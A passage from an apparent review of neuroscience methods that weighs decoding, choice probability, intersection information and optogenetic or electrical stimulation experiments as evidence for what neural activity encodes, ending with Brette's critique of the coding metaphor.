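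This answer can't apply directly to fMRI, since no neuron receives voxels as its input. It is more plausible for recorded spikes, but it requires a neuron that receives input from all the cells with large weights, at the right strengths. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that connections between neurons are sparse, so a weighted sum that is easy for a researcher to compute may be one that no neuron computes. Most neurons in the cortex also only excite their targets, so a negative weight on one of them would require a relay through an inhibitory cell. A linear decoder can therefore overestimate what a downstream neuron could extract. It can also underestimate it, because single neurons can combine their inputs nonlinearly.

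Even if some neuron could have the right weights, it doesn't follow that any neuron does. Stringer and colleagues' linear decoders, for instance, distinguished orientations far more finely than mice do in behavioural tasks. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that decoding can't show that the brain uses the information, or even that it could. The second claim seems too strong for recordings of neurons. If a weighted sum of a few dozen cells recovers a stimulus, that is reasonable evidence that a later stage could recover it too, but very weak evidence that one does.

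An obvious remedy is to compare decoding with behaviour. Williams and colleagues scanned people who were judging shapes and could decode the shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in object recognition. In the later area, they could decode the category only on trials that people got right. The early areas showed no such difference, which suggests that only the information in the later area guided the judgements. Ritchie and colleagues think such results help but aren't sufficient, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses. They see more promise in tests that predict the details of behaviour from a psychological model. For example, people tend to categorise an object faster when the brain response to it lies further from the decoder's boundary between two categories. This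 test relies on a specific account of how the brain turns activity into a response, so a region is less likely to pass it by accident, although one that only received a copy of the relevant signal still could.

### Choice probability

Researchers who record single neurons have their own measure of the link to behaviour. Kenneth Britten, William Newsome and colleagues (1996) recorded from MT while monkeys judged which of two opposite directions a noisy field of dots was moving in. For each neuron, they took trials with the same stimulus and sorted them by the monkey's choice. Call the spike count $r_{+}$ when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction and $r_{-}$ when it chose the opposite one. The choice probability is

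$$CP = P(r_{+} > r_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{+} = r_{-})$$

for one trial drawn at random from each group. If the counts were 12, 9 and 11 before one choice and 8, 10 and 9 before the other, the first group would win seven of the nine possible pairings and tie one, for a choice probability of 0.83. The stimulus must stay fixed because strong motion in the preferred direction increases both the neuron's firing and the number of choices in that direction. Without this precaution, the neuron would seem to predict choices simply because both depend on the dots.

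Across 299 neurons in four monkeys, the average choice probability was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. This is a small effect. If spike counts follow a normal distribution, 0.55 means that the average counts before the two choices differ by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, or about half a spike for a neuron that fires 10 ± 3 spikes on a trial. But the effect was reliable across the sample, and it appeared within 50 milliseconds of the start of the response, even when the dots had no net motion.

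The natural interpretation is that MT neurons contribute to the decision, so that when one of them happens to fire more, it pushes the monkey towards its preferred direction. But shared noise can produce the same number in a neuron that contributes nothing. Suppose that the choice depends on whether an internal quantity $D$ is above or below its average, and that a neuron's noise has correlation $\kappa$ with $D$. For normally distributed noise,

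$$CP = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Let $D$ be the summed activity of 100 neurons, with a noise correlation of 0.12 between each pair, the average that Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome measured in pairs of motion neurons. Each neuron in this pool has a choice probability of 0.66. Another neuron that has the same correlation with every member of the pool but does not contribute to the decision has a choice probability of 0.65, even though silencing it would not change any choice. Noise that enters later in the decision would lower both probabilities towards the value that Britten's team found, without making them easier to tell apart.

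Another explanation is feedback, in which the decision forms elsewhere in the brain and signals then travel back to the sensory area. The neuron's activity might then result from the choice instead of leading to it. Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming found signs of this in 2009 in another visual area, V2. The stimulus influenced their monkeys' choices mostly early in each trial, but the neurons' activity still predicted the choices later, when their information about the stimulus mattered less. Pohl and colleagues cite similar evidence from people, in whom motor activity that reflected the coming choice fed back into early visual areas. The effect started early in Britten's recordings, which makes feedback less likely to explain all of it but doesn't rule out shared noise.

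### Stimulus and choice information on the same trial

A population can carry information about the stimulus, predict the animal's choices, and still contribute nothing to its success. Panzeri and colleagues therefore propose defining the neural code as the set of activity features that carry sensory information the animal uses to choose correctly. They call this set the intersection of stimulus and choice information.

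Their main example is an animal that must go left when it sees green and right when it sees blue. The researcher records $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first-spike times of two neurons. Both neurons fire earlier for green, so the sum $r_1 + r_2$ reveals the colour. On a plot of $r_2$ against $r_1$, the line that best separates the colours is $r_1 + r_2 = \text{constant}$. Suppose that the circuit downstream has no information about when the stimulus appeared. It can respond only to which neuron fired first, so the line that separates the animal's choices is $r_1 - r_2 = \text{constant}$. The two lines are at right angles, and the animal's choice does not depend on the colour.

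The same thing happens with two binary digits. Let $S$ be the stimulus, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $Z$ be an independent coin toss inside the brain. The population response is $r = (S, Z)$ and the choice is $C = Z$. Then

$$I(S;r) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(r;C) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(S;C) = 0$$

A decoder recovers the stimulus without error. With the stimulus fixed, the $Z$ component predicts every choice, so its choice probability is 1. Both standard tests give perfect results, even though the animal is guessing and is right half the time.

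To detect such cases, Panzeri and colleagues compare stimulus decoding and choice within each trial. Their simplest measure is the probability that the decoder identifies the stimulus and the animal also chooses correctly. They compare it with the chance level, which is the product of the two separate probabilities and the value expected if decoding and choice were unrelated. In the $(S, Z)$ case the decoder is always right and the animal is right half the time, so the measure and the chance level are both 0.5. If a decoder and an animal are each right 80% of the time, the chance level is 0.64, and the measure reaches 0.80 only if they make their errors on the same trials. The comparison requires errors, because if the animal and the decoder were always right, the measure and the chance level would both be 1 whether or not the animal used the decoded information.

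An older method uses averages to test whether the stimuli that are hard to decode from the neurons are also hard for the animal. Panzeri and colleagues show that this method can give the wrong answer if a third feature of activity drives the animal's correct choices. As the colours become more alike, decoding from the spike times and the animal's performance both get worse, and the two curves match closely even though the animal does not use the colour information in the spike times. The problem is visible only in individual trials, where the animal is no more likely than usual to choose wrongly when the spike times indicate the wrong colour.

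### Measuring the intersection in bits

That measure still depends on the researcher's choice of decoder, which may resemble nothing in the brain. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, define intersection information without a decoder. They begin with shared information, $SI(C:\{S;R\})$, which is the information about the choice that is available both from the stimulus alone and from the neural response alone. To compute it, they consider every joint distribution $q$ of stimulus, response and choice that preserves two observed relations, the one between stimulus and choice and the one between response and choice. They then find the largest value of

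$$I_q(S;R) - I_q(S;R \mid C)$$

This quantity alone won't do, because two unrelated variables can share information about a third. Suppose that an animal presses a lever only if a light is on and an unrelated neuron happens to be active, each with probability one half. The light alone gives 0.31 bits about the choice, the neuron alone gives 0.31 bits, and the formula counts all of this as shared, although the neuron carries no information about the light. Pica and colleagues therefore also compute the information about the stimulus that response and choice share, and take the smaller of the two:

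$$I_{\mathrm{II}}(S;R;C) = \min\{SI(C:\{S;R\}),\; SI(S:\{R;C\})\}$$

The result can't exceed the stimulus information in the response, the choice information in the response, or the information the choices carry about the stimulus. In the $(S, Z)$ case the choices carry no information about the stimulus, so the intersection is zero. The table compares this case with three variations.

| Population response and choice | Stimulus information | Choice information | Correct choices | Intersection information |
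|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = (S, Z); the choice equals Z | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 0 bits |
| r = (S, Z); the choice equals S | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |
| r = (S, Z); the choice equals S if Z = 0 and its opposite if Z = 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 0 bits |
| r = S; the choice depends on a separate copy of S elsewhere in the brain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |

The last two cases show the limits of the measure. When $Z$ determines whether the choice is reversed, flipping the $S$ component would flip every choice, so the brain does read out $S$, but in a way that never helps the animal. Zero intersection information therefore rules out a contribution to performance but not an effect on behaviour. When the recorded population holds only a copy of the signal, the measure takes its maximum value, although removing the population wouldn't change behaviour. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that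 their method can't distinguish a population that transmits information to the decision from one that only correlates with it, and they suggest combining the method with optogenetics.

They applied the measure to 299 neurons in the touch cortex of rats that told textures apart with their whiskers. The rats were right 76.9% of the time, which left enough errors to analyse. Spike timing and spike rate carried about the same information about texture (0.009 and 0.0085 bits per neuron), so decoding alone would have ranked them about equally. But intersection information was higher for timing, at 0.007 bits against 0.003. About 80% of the texture information in spike timing also informed the choice, compared with about 30% of that in the rate. This runs against the common assumption that the brain relies mainly on rates. However, the evidence comes only from recordings, so timing could merely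 reflect something else that drives the choice.

A second analysis compared two brain areas in mice that reported whether a sound came from the left or the right. About 24% of the stimulus information in the auditory cortex also informed the choice, compared with 73% in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links senses to movement. This evidence is less secure. Intersection information in the two areas was 0.0023 ± 0.0008 and 0.0036 ± 0.0008 bits. If the ± values are standard errors, as the other comparisons suggest, they don't fit the reported significance of p < 10⁻⁶. The method also requires estimating the joint distribution of stimulus, response and choice, which is feasible for single neurons but much harder for large populations. In addition, the several competing definitions of shared information can give different values.

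### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

The framework of Pohl and colleagues places readout alongside three other properties that scientists look for when they claim that a response $r$ represents a feature $s$. These three properties concern the relation between the response and the world, where $n$ stands for any other features:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}$$

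Each runs from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the fraction of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the fraction of the response's variability that the feature explains. Invariance is high if other features explain little more of the response's variability once the feature is known. If $Z$ in the $(S, Z)$ example were the colour of the stimulus instead of an internal coin toss, the population would have a sensitivity to $S$ of 1, a specificity of 0.5 and an invariance to colour of 0.

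These measures help with the puzzle about faces and the retina because specificity and invariance can increase on the way from the eye to the cortex, even though sensitivity to a person's identity can't. Unlike retinal cells, neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond to an object's category largely regardless of its orientation. Researchers can therefore use the measures to detect what visual processing achieves without assuming that the brain reads its own activity linearly.

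Like decoding results, they depend on which features the researcher considers. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, with a variety that turns red when ripe. A neuron that responds only to red will appear sensitive to ripeness. If the researcher switches to apples that can be ripe while still green and holds colour fixed, the neuron will no longer appear sensitive to ripeness.

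Functionality, the fourth property, means that later processes get their information about the feature from this response. Pohl and colleagues give it no formula, because using information is a causal relation, which no measure of statistical dependence can establish. In the apple experiment, activity might spill over from the neurons that guide the decision into a neighbouring area with no role in it. Another area might monitor what the person does. Both areas would carry information about ripeness and about the choice to eat, but neither would be functional as a representation of ripeness. Recording more neurons makes such explanations less likely but can't eliminate them, since an unrecorded population may always be driving both the recorded activity and the choice. The direct test is to change $r$ while leaving the stimulus and the task alone. The effect may appear in other neural activity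 rather than in behaviour. For example, stimulating the frontal eye field of monkeys increased the information about the stimulus in visual area V4.

### Use and usability

Baker and colleagues separate several claims that people tend to conflate when they call a state a "representation". The state may carry information, the information may be useful (relevant to the animal's goals), it may be in a usable format (one that a later stage could process), and the animal may actually use it. For a rat looking for food in a maze, detailed information about wall texture is usually not useful, even if a linear decoder can recover it easily. If the rat decides to climb out, the same information becomes useful without any change in its format. Conversely, information about object identity in the retina is useful, but its format is one that no simple decoder can handle.

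This distinction resolves part of the dispute over linear decoders. Successful linear decoding is decent evidence that a code is usable, subject to the doubts about real neurons' connections, but it is only a reason to investigate whether the brain uses that code. Baker and colleagues don't rank one concept above the other, because they serve different purposes. Usability is the main concern in designing brain-controlled prostheses, but use may matter there too, because studies of macaques suggest that the activity patterns that work well for controlling a device are largely ones the brain already produces.

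Errors are easier to explain if a code is defined by how the brain uses it. A person who puts on prism glasses that shift the visual scene will at first reach to the wrong side of an object. Her visual system still carries nearly all the information about where the object is, and a decoder trained while she wore the glasses would locate it correctly. She makes a mistake because the rest of her brain misinterprets the activity in her visual system. A definition based on information alone cannot describe this as a mistake.

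The readout view's difficulties are mostly about what counts as a reader. The puzzle about the retina remains, because the rest of a person's visual system does extract identity from retinal activity. The retina would then represent faces at least for its owner, as an encrypted file represents its contents for whoever holds the key. To avoid this, the view has to limit how much work the reader may do, just as supporters of the decoding view limit their decoders. The view also can't require every code to affect behaviour. Someone may hold a phone number in memory and never need it, so Baker and colleagues also count effects on other systems within the brain as use. But almost all neural activity affects some other neurons, so this version of the criterion excludes much less.

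Finally, showing that the brain uses some activity doesn't establish what that activity represents. Neurons in a frog's optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, respond to small dark moving spots, and the frog needs these neurons to catch prey. Researchers have known this for decades but still disagree about what the neurons represent.

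## The view that a code must be tested by writing activity into the brain

On a stricter view, finding out what some activity represents requires writing that activity into the brain. If a group of neurons encodes rightward motion, activating it when nothing is moving to the right should make the animal act as if something were. A population that only holds a copy of the signal can have as much intersection information as one that drives the choice, but it would fail this test because activating it would not change the animal's behavior.

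Silencing neurons reveals less about what they encode than writing activity into them does. Silencing both retinas would abolish a monkey's judgements of motion, colour and faces without revealing what any retinal neuron encodes. Writing activity in should cause a particular error, and the researcher can check whether the proposed code predicts that error.

*Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation experiments in the visual cortex, gives an example of why recordings may not be enough. People see no coherent depth when every dot that is bright in one eye's image is dark in the other's. Yet some neurons in the visual cortex still respond consistently to the offset between the two images.

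### Electrical current in the motion area

In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tried the test in MT. Neurons there form columns that share a preferred direction of motion, so a weak current from one electrode mostly excites neurons with similar preferences. Monkeys watched a patch of dots for one second. A percentage of the dots, called the coherence, moved together in either the preferred direction of the neurons at the electrode or the opposite direction, while the rest flickered at random. On half the trials, the researchers passed current through the electrode while the dots were visible. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two targets, and earned a reward for choosing the direction in which the dots had actually moved.

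Without current, the proportion of choices in the preferred direction rises with coherence along an S-shaped psychometric curve. A logistic function with an added term for the current describes both kinds of trial:

$$P(\text{preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\,c + d\,m)}}$$

Here $c$ is the coherence, counted as negative for motion in the opposite direction, and $m$ is 1 on trials with current and 0 on the others. The current shifts the curve sideways by $d/b$, the amount of real motion that would have had the same effect. If the current had merely disrupted the neurons, the monkey would have made more errors in both directions, and the curve would have become flatter instead of shifting. The shift was significant at about half of the 62 sites, and at all but one of these it favoured the preferred direction that the researchers had measured beforehand. The monkeys chose this way even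 though they lost rewards by doing so.

DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, found that tuning to binocular disparity, which was irrelevant to the task, probably explains why the other half of the sites had no clear effect. Binocular disparity is the small difference in position between the two eyes' images that indicates depth, and most MT neurons are tuned to it as well as to direction. The researchers measured disparity tuning at 102 sites in three monkeys, set the dots to a depth that activated each site strongly, and repeated the direction task. At one site with weak disparity tuning, $d/b$ was 38.7%, so with no net motion the monkey chose as it normally would have when 38.7% of the dots moved in the preferred direction. At a site with strong disparity tuning, the current had no significant effect.

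In two of the monkeys, the shift was smaller at sites with stronger disparity tuning (correlations of −0.69 and −0.52). In the third monkey, the size of the shift was unrelated to disparity tuning. Poor direction tuning probably doesn't explain the ineffective sites, because the researchers stimulated only where direction tuning was strong, and direction tuning was unrelated to disparity tuning in 571 separate recordings. One of the first two monkeys also did a depth task, in which stimulation instead had larger effects at sites with strong disparity tuning.

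DeAngelis and Newsome think that the monkeys used different strategies. The third monkey, which seemed to draw on both kinds of site, could also detect weaker motion than the other two (16% coherence, against 22% and 23%), as expected if it was pooling more neurons. Neurons with equally good direction tuning passed the writing test in one animal and failed it in another, which complicates the simple claim that MT neurons encode direction. The test therefore partly measures how an animal has learned to do a particular task.

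The test can also distinguish between detailed hypotheses about what neurons encode. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* describes a display of two transparent sheets of dots that move in opposite directions and together look like a rotating cylinder. Both directions are always present, so a pure signal for rightward motion shouldn't favour either rotation. The direction of rotation depends on which sheet is in front. A neuron that prefers near dots moving right therefore prefers anticlockwise rotation, and one that prefers far dots moving right prefers clockwise rotation. Cicmil and Krug's review includes one experiment in which electrical current biased monkeys' decisions towards the stimulated site's combined preference for two visual properties. Neither preference alone would explain this bias.

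Monkeys can report only a choice, so a shift in their choices could reflect what they saw or how they decided. People can describe what they saw. Cicmil and Krug describe an epilepsy patient who saw a "blue, purple colour" during stimulation through an electrode over a colour-selective region. The same electrode later recorded its largest response to blue-purple. Results for faces are less consistent. In one study, at about two-thirds of face-selective sites, stimulation made patients hallucinate faces or briefly lose the ability to name familiar ones. In another, stimulating a face area produced either no effect or a simple spot of light.

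### Detectable, sufficient, necessary, natural

Researchers often describe the results of such experiments as showing a "causal role", which can mean at least four things:

| Claim about the activity | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Detectable | The animal can learn to report that the experimenter has activated the neurons |
| Sufficient | Inducing the activity without the stimulus produces the behaviour that the stimulus normally produces |
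| Necessary | Removing the activity while the stimulus is present impairs that behaviour |
| Natural code | The stimulus itself normally evokes this activity, and later stages normally use it in this form |

An animal can learn to detect activity that previously meant nothing to it. Activity can be sufficient but not necessary if a second pathway carries the same signal. Activity that works only in combination with activity elsewhere can be necessary without being sufficient.

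Showing that a pattern of activity is sufficient to produce a behavior also does not establish that the brain naturally uses that pattern. Suppose a monkey chooses "right" whenever the summed activity of two neurons, $r_1 + r_2$, exceeds 10, and rightward motion evokes the response (6, 6). An experimenter who induces (12, 0) will also make the monkey choose "right", even though motion never produces that pattern. The experiment shows that these neurons influence the choice, but it would be wrong to infer that the first neuron encodes motion by itself.

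By these standards, current in MT is sufficient to bias a judgement, though dots were on the screen throughout, so the current added to a visual signal instead of replacing one. The evidence for necessity comes from a 1988 experiment in which Newsome and Edmond Paré damaged parts of MT with a toxin. Monkeys then needed far more of the dots to move together to judge the direction of motion, although they recovered within weeks. Neither experiment shows much about the natural code. The current excites all the cells near an electrode in step, which poorly imitates the activity that moving dots produce.

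### How an experiment with light runs

Holographic optogenetics can activate neurons chosen by their tuning, which an electrode cannot do in the mouse visual cortex. The neurons must produce both a light-sensitive protein and a protein that glows more brightly when the cell has been firing. Researchers can then use one laser to record activity and another to change it.

In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, the researchers tested each neuron's sensitivity to light and adjusted the laser power accordingly. They showed the mouse moving stripes, worked out each neuron's preferred orientation during the session, and then assembled groups of neurons to activate. A liquid-crystal device produces the separate spots of light by delaying parts of the laser beam by different amounts. In the most widely used version, each spot then traces a spiral over the cell body, according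 to *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation*.

In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) showed each image 50 to 100 times while recording about 2,000 neurons. A computer took eight minutes to pick the cells out of a 25-minute recording. They then activated each chosen group 50 times, each time with ten short pulses of light spread over a second. Later analysis matched about 82% of the targets to a real neuron, and 92% of those responded, so they activated about three-quarters of the intended pattern. To measure the effect on the rest of the network, they excluded every neuron within 50 micrometres of a target, since stray light could have activated it directly.

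How researchers choose which cells to activate determines what the experiment tests. Most choose cells by their tuning, but in *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a mouse would push or pull a lever, then targeted the neurons with the largest weights. This links decoding directly to perturbation, but a neuron can have a large weight simply because it helps the classifier cancel noise. If activating such a neuron has no effect, the decoded signal may still be part of the code.

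### From detecting activity to acting on it

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, measured the smallest amount of activity that a mouse could notice. They worked in the barrel cortex, which receives touch signals from the whiskers, and chose neurons because they produced the light-sensitive protein, regardless of what they responded to. The mice first learned to lick for sugar water when light activated a broad patch of cortex. The researchers gradually dimmed the light, then switched to holographic stimulation of 200 chosen neurons. By the end of this stage, the mice licked on 88% of trials with stimulation and 11% of trials without it.

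The team then varied the number of targets from 5 to 200. On average, fewer than half of the targets responded, so the team used the recordings to count the neurons that became active. Mice could detect about 14 active neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. The detection threshold also fell with practice.

These numbers are very small, but they concern only detection. The mice received rewards for noticing activity in an arbitrary set of cells, whereas Salzman's monkeys lost rewards by following the current. The mice could have earned their rewards by licking whenever they noticed anything unusual, so the experiment does not show whether they felt a touch on the whiskers, a touch somewhere else or something unlike touch.

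James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues came much closer to testing content in 2019. They trained mice to lick in response to stripes of one orientation and to hold back for stripes at right angles to it. They then used light to activate groups of V1 neurons that preferred one orientation or the other. Even with no stripes on the screen, the mice mostly responded as they would have to the matching stripes. The two groups called for opposite responses, so the mice could not have chosen correctly just by noticing that something unusual had happened. Activating enough neurons also recruited others with the same preference, and the activity that followed resembled the response to real stripes. Smaller groups in a deep layer of the cortex worked as well as larger groups near the surface. These results are good evidence that the activity was sufficient to guide the behavior. The resemblance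 to the natural response is also some evidence that the team had engaged the natural code, at least to the extent that the mice applied what they had learned from the stripes and did not learn the meaning of the light patterns separately.

In the same year, Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues reported that activating only two neurons could affect behavior. They too trained mice to lick for one pattern of moving stripes and not for another, but they used a different method to choose which cells to activate. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* explains that they built a graph in which each node was a neuron and each edge was a statistical dependence between two neurons' activity. They used the graph to find neurons likely to set off the whole group active on correct trials. Activating two of these neurons reactivated the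 group and improved performance, and sometimes triggered correct licking with no stripes on the screen. Activating neurons unrelated to the task made performance worse. This last result suggests that good performance requires undisturbed activity in the group, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers disturbed the group by adding activity, not by removing it.

According to the review, experiments that chose cells by their average responses activated 10 to 30 neurons. Two is far fewer, and well below the roughly 14 that Dalgleish's mice could detect. The selection of cells may explain the difference, but later work shows that small groups can have surprising effects. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) activated more than 1,000 groups of neurons in V1 while 15 mice looked at a grey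 screen. The neurons in each group preferred the same orientation. The researchers trained a decoder on responses to real stripes and applied it to the neurons they had not stimulated. Activating 10 to 100 neurons moved the decoder's estimates towards the group's orientation, while activating only one or two moved them away from it.

Ogando and colleagues trace the reversal to a class of inhibitory neurons that receive input from cells with a given preference and suppress other cells with the same preference. Activating a couple of neurons tuned to vertical can therefore leave the surrounding network with less evidence for vertical than before. This does not contradict the result from Carrillo-Reid's team, which trained its mice and chose cells for their place in the network.

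The method also works outside the sensory areas. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at a particular location, and researchers had long proposed that they form a map the animal uses to navigate. The evidence for this was mostly correlational or came from damage to the hippocampus as a whole. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) had mice perform a spatial memory task in virtual reality, identified the place cells that encoded important locations in it, and activated a small number of them. This was enough to bias the mice's behaviour, though it doesn't show that a mouse needs those particular cells to find its way.

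Sometimes a perturbation changes the recorded activity without changing behaviour. Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues (2025), in *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*, trained mice to tell rough from smooth sandpaper with their whiskers and built a linear decoder that predicted from activity in the barrel cortex whether the mouse was about to choose correctly. On half of the trials when the decoder predicted an error, they activated neurons that preferred the texture present. On some of the trials when it predicted success, they activated neurons that preferred the other texture. Both interventions moved the activity along the axis that the decoder used to predict choices, but in seven mice the researchers saw no change in the choices.

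On the strict view, the proposed code failed this test. But the result is only weak evidence against the code, because the stimulation was brief, came only about half a second before the signal to respond, and reached only some of the neurons that respond to texture. Other brain areas may have already determined the choice. A negative result counts against a proposed code only if the researcher has good reason to think that the induced pattern was strong, complete and early enough to affect behavior.

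### Whether the induced activity resembles vision

Two recent experiments bear on the natural code because they compare the effects of stimulating neurons with light to the effects of seeing. Shin and colleagues studied illusory contours, which are nonexistent edges that people and many animals perceive because the surrounding shapes line up to suggest them. They showed mice images that suggested a bar, and control images that recombined halves of those images so that the same pieces no longer suggested a bar. About 4.3% of the neurons in the upper layers of V1 responded to an illusory bar but not to the control images. Other neurons responded to the individual pieces, whichever image contained them.

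The team trained a decoder to tell apart the responses to four images, two with an illusory bar and two without. With the screen blank, they then activated about 18 of the illusory-contour neurons and applied the decoder only to cells far from any target. On average, it assigned 40% of these trials to the image that the activated neurons preferred, where chance was 25%. The same kind of decoder was right on 48% of held-out trials with real images, so the activity that spread through the network resembled the visual response fairly well. Activating about 22 of the neurons that responded to the pieces did not produce a recognisable pattern in the unstimulated cells. Activating neurons selective for the control images was much less effective than activating the illusory-contour neurons, even when the number of targets was matched.

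This is strong evidence that a few neurons can set off a natural-looking pattern in V1. It isn't evidence that the mouse saw a bar, because the researchers did not test behaviour during stimulation. Such a test should be possible, since earlier studies had shown that mice trained on real edges respond to illusory ones in the same way. When the researchers set the illusory-contour neurons' activity to zero in the recorded data, the decoder no longer treated real bars as similar to illusory ones. This shows that the decoder needed those neurons, but it doesn't show that the mouse does.

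Shin and colleagues also conclude that the neurons responding to the pieces pass information to higher visual areas, while the illusory-contour neurons mainly act within V1, but the evidence for this contrast is thin. In the higher areas, the decoder matched the image on a median of 27.8% of trials for the first kind of neuron and 27.5% for the second. Only the first result was significantly above chance, but it came from twice as many groups of neurons.

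Abdeladim and colleagues used their wide-field microscope for a similar test with ordinary stripes. They trained a decoder on responses to stripes at four orientations, activated groups of V1 neurons that preferred the same orientation, and measured how often the decoder assigned the evoked activity to that orientation. With all the recorded neurons, it did so on 31.6% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. This was partly expected, because the recorded neurons included the stimulated ones. With V1 excluded, the figure was 27.1%, about two percentage points above chance. Activating V1 neurons therefore evoked activity in other areas that faintly resembled responses to visual stripes. Here too, the researchers did not test whether the mice acted on the evoked activity.

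### The same current in two brain areas

Researchers can decode much the same task features from many brain areas. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) propose that areas differ less in what information they contain than in how they arrange it. The researchers used stimulation to test this proposal.

Two monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction by looking at any point on a surrounding ring. More accurate answers earned more juice, but coloured parts of the ring increased or decreased the amount. In 41,106 choices, the monkeys followed the motion, but their answers were biased towards the parts that gave more juice. The researchers recorded from MT and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in decisions and the expectation of reward. They could decode both motion and reward from both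 areas.

MT and the prefrontal cortex differed in how direction and reward were arranged in population space. Changing the direction of motion moved the population response along one set of dimensions, and changing the reward moved it along a second set. In MT, the two sets were largely separate, so direction could be decoded regardless of reward. In the prefrontal cortex, they overlapped more, and the same population response could go with different directions under different reward conditions. Recording neurons one at a time would not have revealed this difference. In a simulation, Ruff and colleagues gave neurons the same direction tuning and drew the effect of reward on each neuron from the same distribution. Some random draws produced separate dimensions and others overlapping ones.

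To predict what stimulation would do, the researchers trained an artificial network with two modules. The first received the direction of motion and the positions of the high-reward and low-reward regions. It had to output them independently, which led it to represent them separately, as MT does. The second used the first module's motion output and the reward positions to estimate the payoff of every possible answer. The network chose the answer with the highest estimated payoff.

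Activating a unit in the MT-like module pulled the choice part of the way towards that unit's preferred direction. Activating a unit in the prefrontal-like module made the network choose the real direction on some trials and the unit's preferred direction on others, and almost never anything in between. If $u(\theta)$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in direction $\theta$, $\theta_m$ is the direction of the dots and $\theta_s$ is the preferred direction at the stimulated site, the two outcomes are roughly

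$$\text{averaging: the direction of } (1-\lambda)\,u(\theta_m) + \lambda\,u(\theta_s)$$

$$\text{winner-take-all: } \theta_s \text{ with probability } p, \quad \theta_m \text{ with probability } 1-p$$

If the dots move at 0°, the stimulated site prefers 100°, and $\lambda$ and $p$ are both one half, averaging gives an answer near 50° on every trial. Winner-take-all gives 0° on half of the trials and 100° on the rest. The mean answer is 50° either way. In a task with only two possible answers, like Salzman's, both rules would appear as a sideways shift of the psychometric curve, so distinguishing them required a continuous ring of possible answers.

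The monkeys behaved as the network had. Stimulating 50 sites in MT shifted their answers to directions between the motion and the site's preferred direction. Stimulating 33 sites in the prefrontal cortex split their answers into two clusters, one at the answer they would have given without stimulation and one at the site's preferred direction. Reward had little influence on the effect in MT. In the prefrontal cortex, the effect was much greater when the high-reward region coincided with the site's preferred direction, as one would expect if the area represents reward and direction jointly.

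One alternative explanation is that the current was stronger, relative to the dots, in one of the areas. Ruff and colleagues tested this by making the motion weaker. In MT, the answers moved closer to the site's preference ($\lambda$ increased), and in the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys chose the site's preference more often ($p$ increased), but neither area started to behave like the other. When the receptive fields of the stimulated MT neurons (the parts of the visual field to which they respond) covered the ring instead of the dots, the current had no systematic effect, so it wasn't just triggering eye movements in a fixed direction.

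The contrast has exceptions. Earlier experiments had found that stimulating MT produced winner-take-all choices when the motion and the site's preferred direction were nearly opposite, and Ruff and colleagues occasionally saw the same when they removed the reward regions. The averaging in MT was also known before they built their network, so only the prediction about the prefrontal cortex was new.

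In both areas, activating neurons that prefer a direction can change the answer in a way that the preference predicts, which supports sufficiency. Ruff and colleagues did not remove activity, so the experiment does not test necessity. It is more informative than most experiments about the natural code, because they measured how each area arranges information in normal activity and used those measurements to predict what kind of error stimulation would cause.

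It is less clear that the arrangement itself causes the difference. MT and the prefrontal cortex also differ in their connections and in how close they are to the final choice. In the network, the prefrontal-like module's output goes straight into a rule that selects the highest value, which tends to produce winner-take-all choices when two peaks compete. A network that kept this rule but represented motion and reward separately in its second module would show whether the arrangement matters by itself.

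## The view that coding is the wrong description of neural activity

People who hold the other three views disagree about when activity should be called a code, but they all keep the word. Brette argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that the word misleads neuroscientists. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 27 commentaries, and Brette replied to them in *Neural coding* (2019).

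### Three meanings of "code"

A scientist who writes that neurons encode a stimulus may mean that their activity varies with the stimulus in an experimenter's data, that it represents the stimulus for the animal, or that it causes later stages to respond to the stimulus. Brette accepts that neuroscientists have found many correspondences of the first kind, but he objects that they then write as if they had also found representations and causes. In a blog post, *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, he argues that "codes for orientation" has no more empirical content than "varies with orientation".

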